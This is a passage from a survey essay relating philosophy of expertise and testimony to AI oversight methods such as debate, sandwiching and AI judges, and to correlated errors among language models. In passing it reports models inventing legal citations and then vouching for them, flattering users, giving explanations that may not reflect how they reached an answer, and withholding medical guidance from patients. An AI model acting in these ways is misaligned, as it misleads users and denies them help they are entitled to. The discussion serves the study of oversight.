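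On a total evidence view, the system's answer is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. A doctor who weighed both readings correctly would still side with the system when they disagreed, because it is right in about 77% of those cases. But the doctor would be only 77% confident, not 95%, and might want a biopsy before operating. When the two readings agree, the doctor could be about 99% confident. A doctor who followed strict preemption would ignore whether the readings agree, and so would miss these differences in confidence.

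The two views can also lead to different diagnoses. Suppose the doctor knows that the system was given only the image, and that the patient once had radiotherapy to that part of the lung, which can leave a scar. Under preemption, the doctor should set the history aside because it is one of the doctor's own reasons. On Lange's view, the doctor should give the system the history and ask again, or weigh the history against its answer. A defender of preemption can reply that the system was an authority on the image, not on the whole patient. That seems right, but the doctor can notice this limit only by keeping the history in mind.

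Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities overlook things. Someone who knows that a system is usually right may assume it has already considered everything they know, as the doctor might assume it has considered the radiotherapy.

Another objection is that preemption can trap people who trust a bad authority, because they have set aside the reasons that might have warned them. Human experts at least show signs of failure, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange says AI systems do not. This is true of a program that only labels scans, but overstated for chatbots, which often express doubt and can print their reasoning. Those signs can mislead, though. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that printed reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer the system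 had already reached.

The remaining objection is that people who replace their own reasons with an AI system's bare verdict understand less. A doctor who defers may not know which features of the image mattered, and may stop using medical reasoning at all. Deferring reduces understanding rather than accuracy, and many patients would accept that for a better diagnosis.

Lange's own rule is that users should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

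1. the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
2. evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
4. the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, because the user defers to the system when no exception applies. A defender of preemption could also accept the exceptions for unproven domains and repeated errors, since a system with those problems is not an authority on the question. The two views disagree mainly about reasons the system may have missed.

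Lange thinks the exceptions give an argument for human oversight that does not depend on ethics, because a person must be there to notice when one applies. Experts who stay alert for exceptions should also keep their skills. But the argument shows only that something has to look for the exceptions. Another program might be better at spotting repeated errors. The case for a person is strongest when that person has information the system lacks.

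Two of the exceptions would almost always apply to a judge in an oversight method. When two debaters defend opposing answers, each disagrees with a comparably reliable system. Under the rule, the judge should then defer to neither, but the rule provides no way to choose between them. Researchers also want scalable oversight for questions on which nobody has been able to test a system, and these fall outside any proven domain. Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

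### Levy on why novices cannot pick experts

Preemption and its rivals assume that people can recognise an authority. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices cannot do so in the cases that matter most.

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig held that novices can gain knowledge by trusting the right expert but cannot have good reasons for that trust. Goldman saw this as a kind of scepticism about testimony, and offered his five sources of evidence as a way to avoid it. Levy agrees that these are the right things to look at, and that people do look at them. But he objects that in a serious dispute, using them well takes the expertise that novices lack.

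Agreement among experts counts for more when the experts are independent. But scientists constantly depend on one another, usually for good reason. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and would doubt a result that conflicted with it. Critics of a scientific consensus call this kind of dependence groupthink. Judging whether they are right requires knowing how much deference is healthy in that field, which may differ between computational linguistics and glaciology.

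Levy finds similar trouble with the other sources. A well-prepared industry spokesman will outshine a real expert who has no training in debate. Climate sceptics take money from interested parties, but they can reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy doesn't think the two are equally corrupting, but he argues that a novice who is really unsure can't establish that they differ. Novices can also check only part of a track record. Drivers, for example, can tell that their new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

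Levy also uses ChatGPT as an example of a system whose success is easy to observe. He has little hope of understanding how it works, but he can tell when it breaks down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This test would miss a fluent wrong answer, which is the kind of failure that scalable oversight has to catch.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts use their own judgement to settle a question in someone else's field, and generally consider the results unreliable. Levy argues that novices do much the same, with even less training, when they decide whether a consensus is independent or a funding source is corrupting. If you learn that you formed a belief this way, you have a reason to doubt it.

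According to Levy, people use Goldman's sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor at one of them. Climate sceptics reason the same way but trust different institutions. Telling them to check credentials won't help, because they will check with the institutions they already trust.

The best reply begins with a concession in one of Levy's footnotes. Choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the chooser can rely on whatever the experts agree about, including which issues would settle the question. Levy doesn't pursue the point, but it weakens his comparison with trespassing. A novice with two experts can start from what both of them accept, rather than setting their own assessment against the experts in a field, as a trespasser does.

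Levy's choice of examples also favours his conclusion. He focuses on long-running public disputes, and he himself says that disputes tend not to last when the track records are easy to read. Goldman's sources may therefore work well on many questions that never turned into long disputes.

### What this means for a human judge

Debate depends on an idea very similar to the one in Levy's footnote. The judge doesn't have to produce an answer, and in OpenAI's human experiments the judge could accept whatever both debaters agreed on. Relying on their agreement is less safe when both debaters are copies of one model, because they may make the same mistake.

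Levy's objection applies fully to a judge who picks whichever debater seems more knowledgeable, since both debaters are trained and resemble his industry spokesman. A debate can avoid the objection only by narrowing the dispute to something the judge can check, such as a verified quotation. When Levy argues that novices have little hope of assessing an issue for themselves, he has in mind people who would have to learn the science first. He does not consider a novice with an adviser whose claims an opponent has tested and who has already found the one passage that matters.

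The experiment on Covid claims comes closest to testing this, because it used the kind of dispute Levy has in mind. If people extend the trust they already have, debate should help mainstream judges more than sceptics. It did in the experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sandwiching also extends existing trust, because researchers can be only as confident in the method as they are in the experts who score it. Levy would not object if the experts deserve that trust, but he gives no reason to extend it to questions that no expert can answer.

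Levy would rather change the environment than coach novices. He notes that when towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers personally, trade associations and stock exchanges helped people decide whom to deal with. He wants similar arrangements that make reliable sources more visible than unreliable ones. For oversight, this is a reason to spend more effort on the rules and incentives that debaters face, and less on training judges. This advice is easier to follow in oversight than in public life because a developer can set those rules.

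### Two theses that treat AI systems as experts and witnesses

All of this assumes that AI systems are similar enough to human experts for the same arguments to apply. Two master's theses in philosophy examine that assumption.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) starts from the problem that most philosophers think testifying requires an intention to communicate, which today's AI systems probably lack. Some have responded by redefining the concepts. Rico Hauswald, for example, defines an epistemic authority as, roughly, anything that indicates the truth strongly enough. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, and he thinks new definitions do little to tell us which AI system to believe.

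He suggests that we instead reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, unless some relevant difference is obvious from the start. To say when this is safe, he adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. An analogy supports a conclusion about an AI system when:

- the human testifier and the AI system share some observable features;
- those features explain the property we care about in the human case;
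- no known difference would break that connection in the AI case.

Bell applies the test to choosing between two AI systems in an unfamiliar subject. He finds that AI systems have features similar to several that Goldman relied on, with gaps in the training data as the counterpart of bias. He concludes that the known differences do not prevent Goldman's approach from applying, so we can expect it to work for AI systems too.

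That conclusion is premature, because Bell's list of features that AI systems have and people lack includes training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under his third condition, the analogy therefore fails for any cue that training can produce without the underlying knowledge. This leaves track records as the safest of Goldman's sources.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, asks more directly whether a language model can be an expert. DuVall thinks that in some subjects, some models meet both Goldman's definition of an expert and a stricter one by the philosopher Thomas Grundmann.

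A model might be an expert without giving a layperson any reason to think so. DuVall therefore collects eleven signs of credible expertise from Goldman, Grundmann and Carlo Martini, and finds that a language model can show eight of them:

- agreement with the consensus in the field;
- approval from recognised experts;
- a good track record;
- the ability to teach;
- caution outside its own subject;
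- awareness of gaps in its knowledge;
- consistency;
- the ability to tell similar cases apart.

Models fail on freedom from bias, because their training data contain human biases, and on selection by the scientific community, which DuVall assumes they cannot join. The remaining sign is skill in argument, which Goldman thought could help a novice infer who knows more. DuVall argues that this skill is no evidence of what a language model knows. Human experts tend to keep quiet when they have no answer they believe, so a quick rebuttal is some evidence of knowledge, but a model nearly always has a rebuttal, whether or not it is true.

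This is a serious problem for any debate judge who relies on such impressions. But DuVall is discussing a single model, and a judge who hears two models can compare their rebuttals. The comparison helps only if the honest side's rebuttals are better in a way the judge can see.

The score of eight out of eleven is less impressive than it sounds, because DuVall counts a model as minimally credible if it is an expert and shows just one of the signs, and asks only what a model could show in principle. Some of the signs are also easy to show. DuVall admits that a man who took all his opinions from a magic 8-ball could win experts' approval if the ball happened to be right. A model that agrees with the consensus because it learned it from its training data adds no evidence beyond what the human experts already provide.

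DuVall also concludes that a language model cannot be a credible ordinary testifier, the kind of source we believe without thinking of it as an expert. DuVall tests this against three theories of testimony. One of them, Elizabeth Fricker's, requires hearers to assess whether a speaker is competent and sincere, and being sincere means believing what you say. It is hard to see how anyone could apply that test to a system that may have no beliefs. Bell also thinks AI systems lack sincerity, but that this makes no difference when we have to choose between two of them.

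### Google DeepMind's three conditions

AI researchers have also drawn on this literature. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* is by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research that expects AI systems to take an active part in producing knowledge. The team defines an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals, such as discovering or explaining something, without sustained human input, and that changes the information others rely on. It might run experiments, report the news or reorganise an archive. The team says such an agent deserves trust if it shows competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

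The team wants competence judged by agreed standards for each subject and by tests that experts supervise. Besides scoring well on factual questions, a competent agent should be able to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree. It should also work out what new information implies. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it may need to revise what it says about the Church's views.

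The team also says that once agents know more than people in important fields, evaluators would have to focus less on whether answers are correct and more on whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Evaluating such agents is the central problem of scalable oversight, but the team covers it in a single sentence. Plausibility and consistency are weak safeguards because training on human approval can produce errors that are plausible and consistent. Testability is a better safeguard because a test can show that the system is wrong.

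Philosophers of science call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The team asks that an agent's conclusions be falsifiable, and that the agent explain how it reached them, which tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make the conclusions no longer hold. The last requirement could be especially useful to a judge, because it commits the agent to something an opponent can attack, much as naming a digit committed the liar in Irving and colleagues' image test.

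The rest of the explanation is useful only if it matches how the agent reached its answer. The team admits that current methods cannot guarantee this, and cites research in which people relied too much on a system just because it gave an explanation.

Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. The team judges an agent by its behaviour, regardless of its internal states. It wants training to reward agents for finding the truth together and to penalise any agent that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another agent. Debate instead rewards each system for winning. Penalising an agent for misleading people requires someone who can tell when it has done so, and debate is meant to make that judgement easier.

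The team also proposes a way to settle conflicts. If two trustworthy agents disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine both their records and decide between them, and its own reasoning would go on record for others to audit. This is the team's closest proposal to debate, and it is very similar to a debate with an AI judge. It also raises Levy's question about experts who assess other experts, since somebody must have a reason to trust the verifier. An auditor who knows less than all three agents is in the same position as the novice.

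The paper cites Goldman, among others, for the idea that trustworthiness involves expertise, but its argument doesn't depend on him. The team does not use his five sources of evidence, even where one would help. For instance, it warns that agents might work together to create a false consensus by producing what look like many independent sources. Goldman makes this point about the guru's followers, but the team cites a report on risks from multiple AI systems instead.

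The team relies more on Hardwig, and seems to make real use of his work in social epistemology. It uses his account of dependence on experts to explain why trust in AI matters. It also draws on his view that a good testifier must be honest and know the limits of their own expertise, which is close to what the team means by virtuous behaviour.

### Competence and audience-orientation

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, borrow much more. They are computer scientists at Oxford, and they ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. From philosophers of trust and testimony they take two requirements for a trustworthy speaker. Competence is the ability to make well-supported claims. Audience-orientation is responsiveness to the needs and circumstances of the people who depend on the speaker. They turn these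 into three conditions for an AI system:

- *Epistemic humility.* The system tells users about its limits in a way they can act on, and keeps doing so when they press it.
- *Epistemic access.* Users can check whether the evidence supports a claim, see why the system chose its sources and challenge the answer.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice.* The system does not discount what people know, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

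A system must meet all three, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. Karnatak and colleagues therefore oppose combining them into a single score, which could hide a failure that affects only some users.

Their main example of missing humility is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. A more careful first answer would not have been enough if the system dropped its caution when the user asked for reassurance. They also cite MetaMedQA, a test of whether models notice when none of the available answers to a medical question is correct. Models that do well on ordinary medical questions do not reliably notice this. That is a reason to doubt DuVall's claim that models know what they don't know, which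 is based partly on a chatbot searching the web for events that happened after its training ended.

On access, they discuss legal research tools that cite real sources. In one evaluation, such tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer can discover this by taking the time to read the case, but a client usually can't, so access mainly helps people who already have some of the relevant expertise. This is Levy's objection again, and Karnatak and colleagues partly avoid it by concentrating on professionals.

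Their last example matters most for oversight. The IatroBench benchmark tested six leading models on 60 clinical scenarios and collected 3,600 responses. In a comparison using 22 of the scenarios, five models gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a doctor rather than a patient, although the medical facts were the same. Karnatak and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise patients' need for guidance.

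The benchmark also compared a physician's ratings of the responses with an AI judge's. Of the responses that the physician considered harmful because they withheld help, the AI judge rated 73% as causing no such harm. Its agreement with the physician was barely better than chance (κ = 0.045, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This is a concern for plans to use AI judges in place of people, because a cautious refusal looks safe to anyone who does not know what the patient needed.

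Karnatak and colleagues distinguish three reasons people defer to an AI system. Some defer because it is easiest, and some because the system gives good signs that it is reliable. Others defer because they pay close attention to misleading signs, and they are the hardest to help. A common remedy for careless trust is to slow people down, for example by asking them to inspect the sources before accepting an answer. Karnatak and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the sources or confidence scores are misleading. They do not cite the experiment in which people became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after searching the web, which would have been useful evidence for this.

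They also describe an AI assistant for development research that declined to answer when it lacked evidence. With only about 50 reports to draw on, it declined between 40% and 70% of the time, and users thought it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. Debate protocols that sometimes return no answer could face the same problem. If a protocol declines too often, people may stop using it before they learn what its refusals mean.

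### What the reference lists show

Lange, Levy, the DeepMind team, and Karnatak and colleagues cite no work on scalable oversight, sandwiching or debate as an oversight method. This is unsurprising for Levy's paper, which is not about AI. The other three papers are about when people should rely on AI systems, and each discusses human oversight or human control, usually meaning that a person can step in when a system in use goes wrong. They do not discuss how a person could judge answers that are beyond them, or produce a training signal from those judgements.

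The DeepMind paper does use the word "debate", but with other meanings. Groups of AI agents might debate to solve problems together, or a model debates to correct its own errors. The paper also cites research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. It cites Amanda Askell for a paper on training language assistants, not for the 2019 call to social scientists. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Samuel Bowman, of models that tell users what they want to hear. Bowman also led the first sandwiching experiment.

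The two literatures appear close together in these papers but are not connected. Karnatak and colleagues base their framework on social epistemology, and the DeepMind team uses some of it, but both apply it to people who rely on finished systems. Neither paper reaches even the grade of citation for scalable oversight.

The two theses address questions close to those studied in research on debate. DuVall's argument that rebuttals reveal little about a model's knowledge bears directly on debate, but in making it DuVall mentions only a single model answering objections. When Bell introduces the problem of choosing between two AI systems, he cites Goldman and Hauswald but not the experiments in which people had to make that choice.

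## Machine learning results that repeat known tests of expertise

Since 2025, machine learning researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Their results suggest that when several models give the same answer, their agreement is often much weaker evidence for that answer than it seems. Goldman made a similar point about human experts in 2001. Whether the newer work is a rediscovery depends on exactly what he showed and whom the researchers cite.

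### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the man who takes a blood thinner at first thinks the herbal remedy is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. He asks a pharmacist who says "yes, it's dangerous" 80% of the time when a remedy is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe. A yes is four times as likely if the remedy is dangerous, so hearing one moves his odds that it is dangerous from even to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

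A second pharmacist, who is just as accurate, also says yes. By Bayes's rule, the man should now multiply his odds by

*P(second says yes | first said yes, dangerous) / P(second says yes | first said yes, safe)*

If the pharmacists reach their views separately, this ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second repeats whatever the first says, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Many real pairs fall in between. Two pharmacists who learned from the same textbook might both say yes 72% of the time when a remedy is dangerous and 12% of the time when it is safe. Once the first has said yes, the second agrees 90% of the time if the remedy is dangerous and 60% if it is safe, so the ratio is 1.5.

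| What the man hears | Chance of hearing it if dangerous | Chance if safe | Odds | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent yeses | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| A yes and an echo | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two yeses from the textbook pair | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The textbook pair are both wrong together 12% of the time, three times as often as an independent pair would be, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their agreement is worth about 1.3 independent opinions.

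Goldman proves the general rule behind these figures. A follower adds nothing if they are as likely to agree with the leader when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Even someone who agrees with the leader only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate doesn't depend on whether the leader is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

He describes two ways for a second expert to do better. One is to reach the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment. The other is to listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

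The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence either way, we could assume that one expert's holding an opinion doesn't make another more or less likely to hold it. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Language models trained on much the same text have similarly learned from shared sources.

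### When a copied opinion still counts

Jennifer Lackey has objected that dependent opinions often do carry extra weight. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna and Beth have written different answers, and Chad has copied Beth. Chad's copying is still some evidence for Beth's answer if he first checked her working, or at least considered whether she was any good at logic. He may have done either, and nobody has done the same for Anna's answer.

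To illustrate the second possibility, suppose the man thinks the first pharmacist is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Her yes raises his probability from 50% to about 73%. A colleague who has asked around about her then adopts her view. If the colleague would do so 90% of the time for a good pharmacist and 30% of the time for a useless one, the man's probability rises to 84%, although the colleague knows nothing about the remedy.

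This example satisfies Goldman's condition. The first pharmacist is more likely to be a good one if she is right, so her colleague is more likely to copy her when she is right. Lackey's cases therefore don't refute the rule, but they show that we can't identify an echo just from the fact that one person relied on another. Barnett has some sympathy with describing them as cases where careful copying makes an opinion partly independent. Coady objects more strongly in *When experts disagree*. He agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and says the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

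Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn tells male chicks from female by how they move their heads. Millions of other people go by how the chicks strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chick is female, and the millions say it is male. Together, the millions count for no more than Dawn, because once you have heard one of them you can predict what all the others will say. Asking one AI model the same question a million times would be much like this, except that the model's answers would vary a little.

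### How alike the models' mistakes are

To measure dependence between models, researchers first have to separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

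*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the results. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than such a pair would. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, and each puts all its probability on one option, their CAPA is 0.42.

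Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

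*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more. Accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Neither company had announced any connection between them, so anyone going by company names would have counted the models as two sources.

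The random baseline is probably too low, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two models might choose the same one for the same reason two students would. This makes it harder to say why models agree, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to believe them, who only needs to know how often they agree on something false.

We can convert these results into Goldman's ratio. Suppose two models answer four-option questions and, like the textbook pair, are each wrong 20% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time. If they chose wrong options at random when both were wrong, the second model's agreement would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would multiply the odds by 2.5, and if they always did, by 1.5. Models can therefore be dependent in two ways,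 by missing the same questions and by giving the same wrong answers to them. Kim and colleagues' 60% measures only the second, while CAPA reflects both.

The pattern also appears outside multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions counted for less. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest.

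### When one model judges another

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and shared mistakes distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge therefore marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

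Suppose a judge gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the model it is grading gets 90 right. They are both right on 58 and both wrong on 8, and on 5 of those 8 they give the same wrong answer. If the judge marks an answer right whenever it matches its own, it will give the model 63%, which is 27 points too low. If they swap places, the stronger model will also give the weaker one 63%, which is only 3 points too high. The error is large when the judge is the weaker of the two, which is the case that scalable oversight is about.

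The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this method direct calibration, in which a scientist judges a colleague's authority by how far the colleague's views match the scientist's own. Goldman says experts assess one another this way, and that a novice can't. A weak model that grades a stronger one against its own answers is in the novice's position but uses the experts' method. It might do better if it read the stronger model's reasoning, which this test did not include.

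Goel and colleagues had nine judge models use their own knowledge to mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the difference in scores is deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is usually good itself. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

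Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model is trained on a weaker model's answers and ends up outperforming it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the strong model improved more when its mistakes differed more from the weak model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though only −0.35 after they allowed for the gap in accuracy. A weak supervisor seems to be more useful if it correctly answers questions the strong model gets wrong. The researchers say they can't establish causation without a way to make models less alike while keeping them equally capable.

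### Panels of judges

One possible remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth, when the average correlation between their errors is *r*, is roughly

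*k / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

For two sources with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.33, close to the figure for the textbook pair. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. The judges all agreed on 319 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. However, the answer counted as right was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On questions that divided the annotators, some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

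Newer and better judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with panels of small open models on judging which of two responses was better. The three frontier judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Any two of them were both wrong on roughly 5% of the examples, compared with about 0.6% expected from independent judges. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Among the study's six frontier judges, those from different companies were about as alike as those from the same company.

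Adding five weak models to the six frontier judges roughly doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. Goldman similarly says that the weight of a group's opinion depends on its members' reliability as well as their independence, so a small group can outweigh a larger one. Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the correlation alone, because if a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's verdicts get worse.

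Two other studies also found little benefit from voting. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models scored 0.06 percentage points higher than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best of them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen people guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but can't extract it is therefore too generous.

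All these comparisons favour the best single judge, because the researchers used the right answers to identify that judge. Someone without the answers might reasonably prefer a vote to picking one judge at random. To do better, they would need to know the judges' track records.

### Track records where there is an answer key

An AI developer can create a track record for a model in an afternoon, whereas Goldman thought a novice would seldom be able to look up an expert's. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the developer can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of questions of that kind. Developers can also check a model's calibration, in a different sense from Kitcher's. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Users can see which answers to doubt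 from a calibrated model's confidence, but not from an overall accuracy score.

Both kinds of record apply only to questions like those in the test. In Hossain and colleagues' results, an advantage on one dataset disappeared on another. Three Gemini judges averaged 87% on the first dataset, and five small open models averaged 66%. On the second, a dataset of safety preferences, both groups averaged 65%. GPT, Claude and Grok fell from 92% to 71%. The second answer key may account for some of the decline, since people often disagree about which response is safer. But a developer who had chosen the Gemini judges for their record on the first dataset would have done no better on the second than with the small open models.

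Measuring whether judges are independent also requires known correct answers. CAPA's correction for chance depends on each model's accuracy, and the correlation between two judges' errors can't be calculated until someone has identified the errors. When models agree on a question nobody can check, researchers have to use checkable questions to estimate how strong the evidence from that agreement is.

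That estimate may carry over better than accuracy does. The accuracy of GPT, Claude and Grok fell by 21 points, but the correlation between their errors barely changed, going from 0.56 to 0.60. Kohli's panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on four different tasks, although its accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%. However, the correlation among the Gemini judges fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Still, a developer may have a better idea of how far to discount the models' agreement on a new kind of question than of how often the models will be right. Nobody has tested this on questions without answers, which by definition can't be done directly.

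Goldman's solution was to wait until anyone could check the claim, as in his eclipse example. This works for an AI system's forecasts and repairs. It is less useful for a claim that a new model is safe to release, because the claim may only be proved wrong by the accident the check was meant to prevent.

### Signs of credibility

Models also have to decide which sources to rely on, for instance when they search the web. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a disputed question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and told them to answer using only two web passages, one supporting each answer. A passage's win rate was how often the model's answer matched it.

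Another model then edited the passages. Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a neutral tone either had no effect on its win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models also could not explain their choices, because their ratings of how convincing a passage was had little connection with which passages won.

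Wan and colleagues see this as a gap between the models and people, who according to earlier research give weight to references and tone. The models may not have been wrong to ignore them. A model had added the references to a passage without otherwise changing its argument much, so they were more like a confident manner than evidence. Goldman distrusted demeanour for a similar reason. The experiment can't show which signs are worth following, because its questions had no agreed answers. It also used models from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

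A successor, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), gave models good, incomplete, contradictory, unreliable or irrelevant evidence and measured their confidence in their answers. When the evidence was unreliable, their confidence did not properly reflect this, although their answers became more accurate. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident on all but one of the measures. Such evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so in terms of the pharmacist example it has a ratio of 1 and should leave confidence unchanged.

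### Whether these are rediscoveries

The two 2025 papers on shared mistakes are the clearest candidates. Both reach Goldman's conclusion that agreement is weaker evidence when sources are not independent, without citing him or anyone else on expertise or testimony. Goel and colleagues built their measure from statistics that psychologists and other researchers use to check whether two human raters agree. Their idea that judges favour models like themselves comes from a study of recruiters who preferred applicants with skills similar to their own.

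Kim and colleagues both cite and use philosophy. Creel and Hellman, writing in a philosophy journal, worried that if every employer relied on the same algorithm, some people would be shut out of every job. Kim and colleagues tested this with 20 models that scored CVs, where each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Creel and Hellman's idea shaped the experiment, but their subject is fairness rather than whom to believe.

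Both papers are rediscoveries by the definition used here, but the idea is older than Goldman's paper and not exclusive to social epistemology. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes how the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler calculated in 1985 how many independent experts a group of correlated ones is worth. Goldman doesn't cite them. He credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the point that what matters is independence given the truth of the claim. Kohli takes the formula from a 1965 work on survey sampling and the theory of voting from Condorcet. Several fields seem to have arrived at the same consequence of probability theory, and a missing citation to one of them doesn't show that anyone wasted much effort.

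The label fits the other results less well. Machine learning researchers score models against answer keys because their own field has long measured progress that way. Wan and colleagues took their list of credibility signs from studies of how people judge websites, and asked which signs influence models, not which ones a novice should trust. *From Evidence to Belief* names Bayesian epistemology in its subtitle, so it is not a rediscovery, though that field is mostly about how one person should respond to evidence.

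Goldman's novice has to guess how two experts came to agree, whereas Kim and colleagues could compare more than 60,000 pairs of models. They found that the more reliable models are also less independent of each other, a pattern Goldman's argument gives no reason to expect. A novice who follows his advice and looks for experts who are both reliable and independent may find few such pairs among AI models.

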